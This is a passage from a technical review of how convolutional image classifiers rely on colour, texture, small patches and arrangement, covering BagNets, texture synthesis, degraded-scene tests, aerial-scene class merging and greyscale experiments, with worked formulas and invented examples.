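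All such results are hard to interpret because classes with similar meanings usually look alike too, as Filus and Żarski acknowledge. Two breeds of dog are close in WordNet and also share fur, colouring and build. A network that recognised only fur would still mostly confuse dogs with other dogs, so its errors would appear to follow meaning. To separate the two explanations, researchers need classes that look alike but differ in meaning.

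Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, describe a way to find them. They compared the classes' last-layer weights, as Bersch and colleagues did to order their background swaps. They linked the most similar classes and, for each linked pair, looked up the most specific WordNet term that covers both. A deeper term in the hierarchy indicates that the two classes are closer in meaning. On the path to "golden retriever", for example, "animal" is at level 7, "dog" at level 14 and "retriever" at level 17.

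For eight networks trained on Mini-ImageNet, the average depth was between 6.7 and 7.7 across networks and clustering methods, compared with 8.4 to 9.1 for links based on WordNet itself. Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned quite specific relations between classes. That seems generous, since level 7 on the retriever's path is only "animal", and a similar average could come from a mixture of very close and very distant links.

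EfficientNet, a CNN, linked two distant classes, coral reefs and boletes (a kind of mushroom). Filus and colleagues think the reason is purely visual, because both grow in groups. EfficientNet also linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them. MaxViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer, linked robins with stages. Filus and colleagues suggest that both may appear against the sky, and that some instruments on a stage resemble the branches on which robins are often photographed. They based these explanations on a few images, chosen because they resembled the other class most or least. The examples show that networks link some classes by appearance, but not how common such links are or whether colour, texture or shape is responsible.

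### Rocket, road and skyscraper

If a network's features reflect appearance, clustering classes by those features might produce different groups from the ones people chose. Helm, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *Inducing a Hierarchy for Multi-Class Classification Problems*. They used a large pretrained CNN to convert each image into 2,048 numbers. In one version of the method, they compressed these to 128 numbers per image, averaged them over each class and clustered the averages. In another, they compared two classes at a time by choosing a third at random and measuring how similar the task of telling the first class from the third was to the task of telling the second from the third. They then clustered the classes by this similarity.

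The learned groups partly matched the dataset's superclasses. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, grouping by class averages scored 0.40 and grouping by task similarities scored 0.27. Rockets, roads and skyscrapers often ended up in one group, although the dataset lists rockets with vehicles. Whales, sharks and dolphins also often ended up together, although sharks are fish. Helm and colleagues suggest that the superclasses reflect meaning and not necessarily appearance.

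Helm and colleagues do not say what rockets, roads and skyscrapers have in common visually. Colour and texture could explain the group, since all three are often grey and appear with sky. Shape could explain it equally well, since rockets and skyscrapers are tall and narrow, and a road running towards the horizon looks like an upright wedge. Whales, sharks and dolphins likewise appear in blue water and have similar body shapes. Helm and colleagues do not mention the sea in connection with skyscrapers, so this result does not support the example of the glass tower.

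Helm and colleagues also tested whether the groups help with classification. Their classifier first estimated the group and then the class within it, using forests of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. They trained it on a random 10% of the data.

| Groups used on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on the 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Random, in the same sizes as the learned groups | 39.7 and 40.3 |
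| Learned from class averages | 51.0 |
| Learned from task similarity | 53.8 |
| The dataset's own superclasses | 52.9 |

Even random groups raised accuracy by about 13 points, so nearly half of the improvement came from splitting the task into two steps. The amount of computation may have contributed, since the two-step classifier had 2,100 trees when it used the dataset's own 20 superclasses, while the classifier without groups had 300 deeper ones. Helm and colleagues argue, however, that adding trees to the classifier without groups would not have helped much. The rest of the improvement depended on the choice of groups. One learned hierarchy did 0.9 points better than the dataset's superclasses and the other did 1.9 points worse, so grouping by appearance had no clear advantage over grouping by meaning.

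Other evidence suggests that CNNs can separate natural scenes with similar colours. In *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without labels to place each photograph as a point on a flat map. Training moved two randomly altered versions of the same photograph close together and different photographs apart. The alterations included colour changes, which discourage a network from relying on exact shades.

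On the resulting map, the sea, cloud, plain, mountain and forest classes were mostly separate. Forest was next to the oak, pine, maple and willow tree classes, which the dataset places in a different superclass. Böhm and colleagues point out that forests and trees are close both in meaning and in image statistics. The "flatfish" class appeared among the classes of people because many of its photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

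Böhm and colleagues also guessed each image's class from its 15 nearest neighbours on the map, and were right for 51% of images, compared with 15% when they chose the neighbours by comparing pixels directly. The network had therefore learned much more than which colours occur where. However, "mostly non-overlapping" is a judgement by eye rather than a confusion rate, and similar maps of CIFAR-10 show some grouping by appearance. A few birds in flight were among the airborne planes, and bright red cars were next to red fire engines.

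### People and CNNs on degraded scenes

People can also classify scenes from very little, such as a brief glimpse, a view at the edge of their vision or a tiny thumbnail. Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba based their 2001 GIST descriptor on the idea that a scene's coarse layout provides a good deal of information about its type, even if the objects in it are not identified. People can therefore rely on such broad features too, though they may use different ones from CNNs.

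Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, compared them directly. They chose 200 photographs from Places, ten from each of ten indoor and ten outdoor categories, and used 35 versions of each, including the original. The alterations included blurring the picture, adding noise, cutting it into square blocks and shuffling them, drawing a fine grid over it, turning it grey and inverting its colours.

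Tadros and colleagues asked 207 people, recruited online, to say whether each of the 200 scenes was indoors or outdoors. Each person saw every scene once, in a random version, with no time limit. The researchers also tested two CNNs based on the older AlexNet design. PlacesNet was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and its answer was indoor or outdoor depending on which described most of its five most likely labels. InOutNet was trained only to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, using about 710,000 photographs of each.

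Two much simpler classifiers served as comparisons. One used 512 GIST features, which describe edges at four scales and eight orientations in each of 16 parts of the photograph. The other used only the average hue, saturation and brightness of the whole photograph.

| | Original photographs (% correct) | All versions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3 | 87.0 |
| PlacesNet | 98.5 | 74.1 |
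| InOutNet | 98.0 | 76.3 |
| GIST classifier | 88.0 | 63.5 |
| Average-colour classifier | 69.0 | 67.6 |

The CNNs matched people on intact photographs but lost more than 20 points over all versions, compared with about 12 for people. The grid barely affected people, even when it covered every other pixel, but the CNNs became less accurate once the gap between its lines shrank to about the width of the first layer's filters. Shuffling blocks harmed the CNNs less, relative to people, than blur or noise did. This fits the idea that CNNs rely on local patterns, which shuffling moves but doesn't destroy, at least while the blocks are large.

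A classifier that used only a photograph's average colour, given as three numbers, classified 69% of the intact photographs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. At the highest levels of blur and shuffling, it did better than both the CNNs and people, so the CNNs evidently did not use average colour when everything else was gone. At the strongest blur, InOutNet labelled every photograph "outdoor" with high confidence. Tadros and colleagues suggest that its training gave little weight to global information such as average colour because other features were more useful on intact photographs. Turning the pictures grey strongly affected only the average-colour classifier, so neither people nor CNNs needed colour for this task.

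Tadros and colleagues also asked whether people and CNNs made mistakes on the same images. Two classifiers that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the comparison needs an expected value:

expected agreement = p_c × p_h + (1 − p_c) × (1 − p_h)

Here p_c is the classifier's accuracy and p_h is people's accuracy. For PlacesNet over all versions, this gives 0.741 × 0.870 + 0.259 × 0.130 = 0.68, so it should agree with people on 68% of trials even if their errors are unrelated. Both CNNs agreed with people more often than expected, but far less often than their accuracy allowed, and not much more often than the GIST classifier did. People agreed with the majority of other people about 13% more often than expected.

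This experiment cannot show whether networks confuse skyscrapers with water. The outdoor categories included skyscrapers, coasts and rivers, but a network that mistook a skyscraper for a coast would still have correctly classified it as outdoors. The CNNs had also trained only on intact photographs. Tadros and colleagues cite other studies which found that training CNNs on blurred or noisy images makes them considerably better at classifying such images, so part of the gap reflects the networks' training data.

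### Merging aerial scenes that look alike

Confusing similar scenes is a practical problem in aerial photography, where researchers want to identify forest, farmland, housing and water. Balarabe and Jordanov (2024), in *A deeper look into remote sensing scene image misclassification by CNNs*, measured how much such classes overlap in colour, texture and spatial structure, and merged the similar ones. They then fine-tuned Xception, a pretrained CNN, on both the original and the merged classes of four aerial datasets.

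They compared colours with the Bhattacharyya metric, which measures the overlap of two histograms. If p_i and q_i are the shares of pixels in colour bin i, its standard form is

BC = Σ_i √(p_i × q_i), D = −ln BC

The coefficient BC is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no colour in common. The distance D is 0 for identical histograms and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only three bins, for blue, green and grey. A river scene has shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a lake scene 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a car park 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

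- River and lake: BC = √0.30 + √0.12 + √0.01 = 0.994, so D = 0.006
- River and car park: BC = √0.05 + √0.04 + √0.08 = 0.706, so D = 0.35

The river and the lake are nearly identical by this measure. The result would be the same whether the blue pixels formed a winding line, a round patch or random specks.

For texture and spatial structure, Balarabe and Jordanov combined local binary patterns with two distance measures and also used structural similarity. A local binary pattern describes each pixel by comparing it with its eight neighbours:

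LBP = Σ_n s(g_n − g_c) × 2^n, for n = 0 to 7

Here g_c is the brightness of the centre pixel, g_n is that of neighbour n, and s is 1 if g_n − g_c is zero or more and 0 otherwise. If the centre is 100 and its neighbours, taken in a circle, are 120, 130, 90, 80, 70, 95, 110 and 105, the comparisons give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The code is 1 + 2 + 64 + 128 = 195. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the code unchanged because it depends only on these differences.

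A histogram of these codes over an area describes its texture. Balarabe and Jordanov compared histograms using both the Euclidean distance and the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the minimum amount of movement between bins needed to turn one histogram into the other, with each share weighted by how far it moves.

They report that merging overlapping classes reduced misclassification and made the classifier more robust. But some reduction is inevitable, because confusing two classes no longer counts as an error once they are merged. An invented test with 100 images each of dense housing, medium housing, forest and river illustrates this.

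| True class | Correct | Labelled as the other kind of housing | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense housing | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium housing | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Forest | 95 | – | 5 |
| River | 95 | – | 5 |

The network classifies 335 of 400 images correctly, or 84%. Merging the two kinds of housing into one class raises this to 380 images, or 95%, without any change to the network. Merging them also makes guessing easier, because always answering "housing" would be right on half the images, whereas before no single answer was right on more than a quarter.

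A fair test of retraining would therefore convert the old network's answers to the merged classes before comparing the two networks. In the invented example, the retrained network would have to score above 95%, not 84%, to show that training on the merged labels had helped.

Merging any two classes removes some mistakes, so researchers who merge classes by colour and texture should also merge them at random many times, with the same number and sizes of groups. If merging by colour and texture removes many more mistakes than random merging does, the network's errors are concentrated among classes that share those properties. Helm and colleagues included a random comparison. They also kept all 100 classes as possible answers, so their groups could not raise accuracy simply by making the labels coarser.

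Even a clear advantage over random merging would not prove that the network relied on colour or texture. Dense and medium housing have similar colours, but they also contain the same objects in similar arrangements, and the boundary between them is partly subjective. Changing only the colours of the images would test reliance on colour more directly.

### Texture as the intended feature

Texture is often the right feature to use on aerial images. A photograph taken directly above a forest may show only treetops, with no outline to recognise, so a viewer has to identify the forest by its repeated pattern of crowns and shadows. Open water is similarly identified by its smooth or wave-covered surface. A network that used texture in these cases would be using the intended feature, in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, and removing the texture would remove the evidence that a person would use.

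Colour is less dependable. Water can be blue, green or brown, and a deciduous forest changes colour with the seasons. A rule that treats blue areas as water might work on test images from one region in summer but fail on muddy rivers or blue factory roofs. It would then be a shortcut, even though the colour comes from the water in most of the training images. Texture can become a shortcut in the same way if, for example, all the training images of lakes come from calm days.

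Whether texture is enough also depends on which classes the network has to separate. NWPU-RESISC45, one of the datasets that Balarabe and Jordanov used, has separate classes for lakes and rivers. Texture can distinguish both from forest, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from each other, because they have the same kind of surface. They differ in shape, since rivers are long and narrow and lakes are enclosed by land. If a network often confuses lakes with rivers but rarely confuses either with forest, its use of texture is enough to separate water from forest but not lakes from rivers. Merging lakes and rivers into one water class would hide this weakness, because the shape of the water would no longer affect the label.

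The same reasoning applies to photographs taken from the ground. Ripples and a broad blue-grey expanse are part of what makes a picture a view of the sea, so a network that uses them to label it "sea" is not obviously using the wrong method. A skyscraper, however, belongs to its class because it is a tall building, whatever its glass reflects. A network that labelled a glass tower as sea would be giving the surface too much weight relative to the building's form. Researchers can measure that weight by testing networks on images that keep the surface but destroy the form.

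## Networks that see only small patches or scrambled textures

Researchers can destroy an object's form but keep its surface by generating a new image with the same texture statistics as a photograph. They can also leave the photograph alone and restrict the network so that each of its responses depends on a patch only a few pixels wide. CNNs do surprisingly well in both cases, but these results need careful interpretation when applied to ordinary networks, which can use the whole image.

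### Texture synthesis from noise

Gatys and colleagues generated textures with VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and kept its weights fixed throughout. They passed a source image through the network and recorded its Gram matrices, the tables of which filters respond together. Then they passed an image of random noise through the same network and measured how far its Gram matrices were from those of the source:

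L = Σ_l w_l × Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² / (4 N_l² M_l²)

Here G is computed from the source and Ĝ from the noise image, and layer l has N_l filters and M_l positions. The weight w_l is 1 for layers that the experimenters want to match and 0 for the others. In the earlier four-position example, the entry for vertical edges and blue was 5. If the noise image had a 1 there, that entry would add (5 − 1)² = 16 to the inner sum.

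The program then calculates how a slight change in each pixel's value would affect L. It adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers L, passes the new image through the network and repeats this until the matrices nearly match.

Gatys and colleagues synthesised textures by matching the correlations between a network's filter responses to those of a source image. Matching only the first layer gave images with little more structure than noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth of the five pooling steps gave natural textures almost indistinguishable from the source, although very regular structures such as brick walls sometimes failed. The method failed completely with random filter weights, so it depends on what the network learned from photographs. Matching only the average response of each filter in five layers, 1,024 numbers in all, still produced recognisable texture-like patterns.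 Global average pooling keeps the same kind of average.

### Reading labels from position-free statistics

Gatys and colleagues also tested how much these statistics reveal about the object. For each layer, they computed the Gram matrices of the ImageNet training photographs and trained a linear classifier on them, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the entries. Accuracy on new photographs rose with depth. At the last pooling layer, the right label was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19. (This measure is called top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring class.)

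*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) cites this result as a sign that local information such as texture may be enough to solve ImageNet. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the receptive-field formula, a response in the last pooling layer of VGG-19 can depend on a region 268 pixels wide, and the image is only 224 pixels wide. A single response could therefore encode an object's whole outline, and summing over positions would not remove it. For 512 filters, the Gram matrix also has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, about five times as many as the 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 responses it summarises. The earlier layers are a fairer test of local texture because their receptive fields are smaller, and labels were harder to read from them.

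Gram matrices also only partly match human ideas of texture. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed them with 12 CNNs for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "woven". They grouped the images into 47 clusters by their Gram matrices and measured how much an image's cluster reveals about its category. The best result was about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5 (log₂ 47), which on average narrows 47 categories to roughly seven. A classifier trained on the categories might extract more information than clustering did, but similar Gram matrices don't guarantee that people would describe two surfaces the same way.

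### BagNet, a classifier limited to small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) ran a more direct test by modifying ResNet-50 so that it could use only local evidence. They replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position without widening the receptive field. The three resulting networks, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, have final receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels.

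A BagNet in effect cuts the image into small overlapping patches. It converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every class. The network then averages each class's scores over all the patches:

s_c = (1/P) × Σ_p w_c · h(x_p)

P is the number of patches, h(x_p) is the list of 2,048 numbers for patch p, and w_c holds the weights for class c. An ordinary ResNet-50 has the same final step, except that each h can depend on the whole image. In a BagNet, rearranging the patches cannot change the label as long as each patch stays intact.

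Brendel and Bethge report top-5 accuracies of 80.5% for BagNet-17, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6% for BagNet-33. The best older classifiers that counted hand-designed local features had reached about 75%. The table uses slightly lower top-5 figures from Geirhos and colleagues, who compared all three BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. Its top-1 figures for the BagNets come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

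| Network | Patch as a share of the image (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16 | 70.0 | 41.4 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6 | 80.3 | 55.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2 | 86.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 76.1 |

Patches that each cover about 2% of the image are enough to put the right label among the top five in most cases. The gap to ResNet-50 is only 6.5 points by this measure, but about 15 points when only the first answer counts.

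These patches contain what this report calls local shape, as well as colour and texture. Brendel and Bethge examined the highest-scoring patches and found that animals' eyes and legs were important, and that BagNets recognised flamingos mainly by their beaks. Other patches were shortcuts. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because it included some green cucumber whose edges looked like those of an apple.

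### Patch votes for a seaside city

Averaging can go wrong. In a hypothetical example, a network must classify a photograph of a seaside city, divided into 100 patches, as either "coast" or "city".

| Patch content | Number of patches | Coast score per patch | City score per patch | Total for coast | Total for city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Blue water | 40 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
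| Buildings | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| All patches | 100 | | | 120 | 100 |

The averages are 1.2 for coast and 1.0 for city, so the network answers "coast". Each building patch counts for more than twice as much as any blue patch, but there are four times as many blue patches. Real BagNets come fairly close to counting votes. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original for some thresholds.

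However, large blue areas need not determine the class. Sky appears above cities as well as coasts, so training might reduce the coast score of a sky patch to 0. The total for coast would then be 80, and the network would classify the image as "city". Brendel and Bethge found that the forest in a photograph of a deer had little effect on their BagNets' output, which suggests that training can suppress uninformative background even in a network that only averages patch scores. A BagNet still cannot use the skyline as a whole, because no patch contains all of it.

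### Networks and people on texture-scrambled photographs

BagNets ignore the spatial arrangement of local features by design. Brendel and Bethge applied texture synthesis to ImageNet photographs to test whether an ordinary network, VGG-16, ignores it too. The resulting "texturised" images keep many local features but scatter them across the picture. VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1% of the originals and 79.4% of the texturised versions.

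Part of that loss may be unrelated to arrangement, because synthesis also damages local features somewhat. *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (2020) tested a classifier that, like a BagNet, judges each patch independently, so rearranging intact patches should not affect its accuracy. Its accuracy still fell from 71.1% to 62.5% on texturised images. That drop of 8.6 points is not far from the 10.7 points that VGG-16 lost, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

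Brendel and Bethge say that texturising makes the task severely harder for people, but give no percentage. In an experiment in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, people performed at chance when identifying objects from synthesised versions. That experiment used a different texture model, which may preserve less of the object, so its result cannot be used as an estimate of human accuracy on Brendel and Bethge's images. The result is consistent with Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), who write in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* that people are highly sensitive to the arrangement of features in objects and scenes, but not in textures.

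The comparison also favours VGG-16 because texture synthesis preserves the statistics of a VGG network's own responses. The images therefore keep what such a network measures but may lose things that people rely on. Brendel and Bethge add that the synthesis method does not work with ResNet and DenseNet, two later designs, for reasons that were not fully understood. The 79.4% figure therefore applies to VGG-16, and other CNNs may behave differently.

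### Similar errors and additive evidence

Brendel and Bethge also compared the class scores of BagNets with those of VGG-16 and found correlations of 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. BagNet-33 tended to do badly on the same classes as ordinary networks. Neither result is strong evidence about how the networks classify images, because accurate networks often agree whatever method they use, and some classes are hard for every network.

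A stronger test is how a network combines evidence from different parts of an image. A BagNet adds it up. If hiding either wheel of a bicycle lowers the "bicycle" score by 2, hiding both lowers it by 4. In a network that needs only one wheel, the score might barely fall until both are hidden. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid and replaced a quarter of the squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the parts interacted more.

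They also used BagNets to predict which parts of an image matter to other networks. They hid the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the most evidence according to BagNet-17, about 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Choosing the squares with DeepLIFT, a method that has full access to the network under test, left higher probabilities of 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48. The small features that BagNets use are evidently important to ordinary networks too. But this test cannot show that the arrangement of features is irrelevant, because hiding a flamingo's beak would also lower the probability in a network that uses the beak's attachment to a head.

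Brendel and Bethge conclude that many CNNs follow a similar strategy "at least in part". Their results support that qualification, since VGG-16 is much closer to a BagNet than the deeper networks are.

### Whether ordinary networks also use arrangement

A BagNet's accuracy shows that local evidence is enough to classify many ImageNet photographs, but not which evidence a network uses when larger structures are also visible to it. ResNet-50 could recognise a zebra by its stripes, its outline or both, and a BagNet would still classify the same photograph correctly in each case. The difference in accuracy between the two networks is therefore a poor measure of how much ResNet-50 relies on larger structures.

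Whether small patches are enough to classify an image also depends on the images. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same networks on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures with those of random paintings. Top-5 accuracy on these images was 10.0% for BagNet-9, 48.9% for BagNet-33 and 79.0% for ResNet-50. An ordinary CNN can evidently learn to combine evidence over longer distances when small patches no longer identify the object.

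Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether this also happens on ordinary photographs. They trained networks with receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide and froze their weights. They then trained a second network on the resulting feature maps, with their positions either intact or shuffled. Shuffling the feature maps, unlike cutting up the image, creates no new edges.

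The second network greatly improved accuracy on sketches when the first had a small receptive field, but improved it only slightly on ImageNet and a dataset of animal photographs. Shuffling the positions reduced the gain on sketches and eliminated it on the photographs. The gain also mostly disappeared when the second network had only 1-by-1 filters, which add depth but cannot combine neighbouring positions. The second network must therefore have used the arrangement of features, although this helped little on photographs.

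Classes vary widely around these averages. Farahat and colleagues took second networks trained on features in the original order and shuffled the positions only at test time. For each class, they calculated the share of its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed images and false alarms, that remained after shuffling. With 11-pixel features, the share ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes that the network had recognised reliably before shuffling. Zebras, brain corals and fields of rapeseed, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected classes, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected.

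The 11-pixel network also had similar representations for jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, three kinds of bird that share colours and local features. One would expect small patches to produce this grouping by appearance, and networks with larger receptive fields represented the images differently. Farahat and colleagues still found no evidence that any of their CNNs captured the global shape of objects. Widening the receptive field beyond 47 pixels made little difference even for sketches, so the networks seem to combine small features into parts of intermediate size but not into whole shapes.

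Doshi and colleagues tested how much networks use the arrangement of larger parts, with 72 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair use the same 16 square pieces, which form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network solves a pair only if it names both animals correctly from nine options, so guessing would succeed in about 1 pair in 81. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 solved two, one and four pairs respectively. ResNet-50 solved 12, or 16.7%, and the best newer models, which are not CNNs, came close to human performance. The pictures imitate paintings with a plain black texture on grey, so some of ResNet-50's failures may come from the unfamiliar style. The style would not explain why ResNet-50 solved three times as many pairs as BagNet-33 on the same pictures. This difference suggests that ResNet-50 makes some limited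 use of how larger parts fit together.

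## Classifiers tested with colour removed or changed

A small patch of a photograph contains colour, texture and local shape, so the accuracy of a BagNet does not measure how much colour matters by itself. Colour and texture can also vary independently. Clear sky and choppy water, for example, may share a hue but have quite different textures. Researchers can test colour separately by changing an image's colours while leaving its edges and patterns in place.

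### Greyscale and wrongly coloured photographs

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, borrowed a design from psychology, where experimenters ask people to name objects in their usual colours, in grey or in wrong colours. They trained CNNs on ordinary colour photographs and tested them on all three versions. For the greyscale version they replaced the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, repeated three times:

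Y = 0.29 r + 0.587 g + 0.114 b

The wrongly coloured version has the green values in the red channel, the blue values in the green channel and the red values in the blue channel. A strawberry pixel with values of 200, 30 and 40 becomes 30, 40 and 200, a strong blue. In greyscale it becomes 80, 80 and 80.

The experiments used six datasets, including photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200), 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet.

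| Dataset | Scratch, colour | Scratch, grey | Scratch, wrong colours | Pretrained, colour | Pretrained, grey | Pretrained, wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Birds | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Pets | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
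| STL-10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

When tested in greyscale, the network trained from scratch on flowers lost 75 of its 92 percentage points of accuracy. On STL-10, whose ten classes include aeroplanes, birds and ships, the loss was only 6 points. Changing colours reduced accuracy more than removing them on every dataset. Pretraining increased the proportion of accuracy retained in greyscale from 18% to 67% for flowers, but made almost no difference for STL-10. When Singh and colleagues trained three other CNNs from scratch, including BagNet-9, the results again varied more between datasets than between networks.

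Singh and colleagues give these losses only for whole datasets, so it isn't known which classes lose most. They suggest that the number of classes may matter, and so may the kind, because people rely more on colour for natural objects such as fruit than for manufactured ones such as aeroplanes. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the flower dataset and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number, yet the loss on flowers was more than twice as large. A likelier reason seems to be that many flowers and birds have similar outlines and differ mainly in their colouring.

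Networks trained on ImageNet usually lose less accuracy. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% on greyscale versions of the ImageNet test photographs. Rotating all the hues by certain angles also reduced its accuracy sharply. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested three networks and people on 16 broad categories. In greyscale, the networks lost 4.81% on average and people lost 1.88%. Broad categories hide some of the loss, because a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still marked correct.

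*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports the smallest effect, with accuracy changing very little in greyscale for 76 pretrained networks. The study excluded 12 of its original 88 networks that scored below 50% on low-contrast greyscale images, including AlexNet and all three BagNets. This probably removed some of the networks that lose the most accuracy without colour.

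### Whether CNNs group images by colour

A network can lose accuracy without colour and still not treat images of similar colour as similar. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, tested the grouping directly with four sets of images:

- 1,000 squares of a single random colour
- 1,000 images with vertical stripes in two random colours
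- 1,000 "colorgrams", each the average of the top 100 Google Images results for a common English word
- 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10

They passed the images through a ResNet trained on ImageNet and recorded the 512 numbers that it computes for each image just before the class scores. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted each set into about ten groups with similar numbers. To find out whether the groups differed in colour, Nadler and colleagues placed every image at its average colour in a space where distances approximate the differences that people see. Each group then occupies a region of this space, and their measure is

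f = images that lie in the region of exactly one group / all images

If one group contained only blue images, another only red ones and so on, f would be 1. For comparison, the researchers grouped the images at random and also with a wavelet method, which applies fixed filters of several sizes and directions to each colour channel and needs no training.

| Images | ResNet | Wavelet method | Random groups |
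|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Colorgrams | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ResNet's groups were no more distinct in colour than random ones. The wavelet method also did poorly here, perhaps because most of these photographs have a muted average colour and so differ little from one another. The ResNet did respond to colour, since its result for stripes was twice the random one. For the plain squares, the similarity of its numbers had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the colours, compared with 0.95 for the wavelet method.

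Nadler and colleagues found that the CNN often grouped images by texture or simple shapes, such as checks or circles, rather than by colour. One group of striped images contained red and green stripes, nearly black ones and bright purple ones. This counts against the simple claim that CNNs group scenes by colour. A network that did so should have produced at least some groups of mostly blue photographs from CIFAR-10, which has many images of aeroplanes and ships.

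The same study also compared the networks with people. In an online survey, 100 participants who reported normal colour vision saw two pairs of coloured tiles at a time and chose the pair whose tiles were more alike. About 12 people judged each comparison. The ResNet's choice matched the majority's in 56.5% of 200 comparisons, which is not significantly better than guessing, and the wavelet method's matched in 71.0%. For example, the ResNet rated light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, but people consistently disagreed.

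The choice of tiles exaggerates this difference. Nadler and colleagues picked 140 of the 200 pairs because the ResNet and the wavelet method disagreed strongly about them, so when one method agreed with people, the other was likely not to. In the 96 comparisons made up entirely of such pairs, the ResNet agreed with the majority in only 40.6%. In the other 104, it agreed in 71.1%, not far below the wavelet method's 76.9%.

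These findings are compatible with the large losses on birds and flowers. K-means gives all 512 numbers equal weight, whereas the last layer of a CNN has separate weights for each class, as in the example of the glass tower. A few numbers that respond to a yellow breast would hardly affect the overall grouping of photographs, but they could be enough to distinguish two species of warbler.

### Separate networks for shape, texture and colour

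Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, built a classifier that receives shape, texture and colour separately, to measure which classes depend on which cue. They cut the object out of its background and made three versions of it, one for each cue. The shape version is a map of the object's estimated depth, without surface detail. The texture version is four greyscale patches from inside the object, placed side by side in random order.

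Phase scrambling produced the colour version. This method treats an image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave in each colour channel and shifts the waves by random amounts. It removes the outlines and leaves a cloudy pattern in the object's colours. A separate ResNet-18 processed each version, and a small network combined the results.

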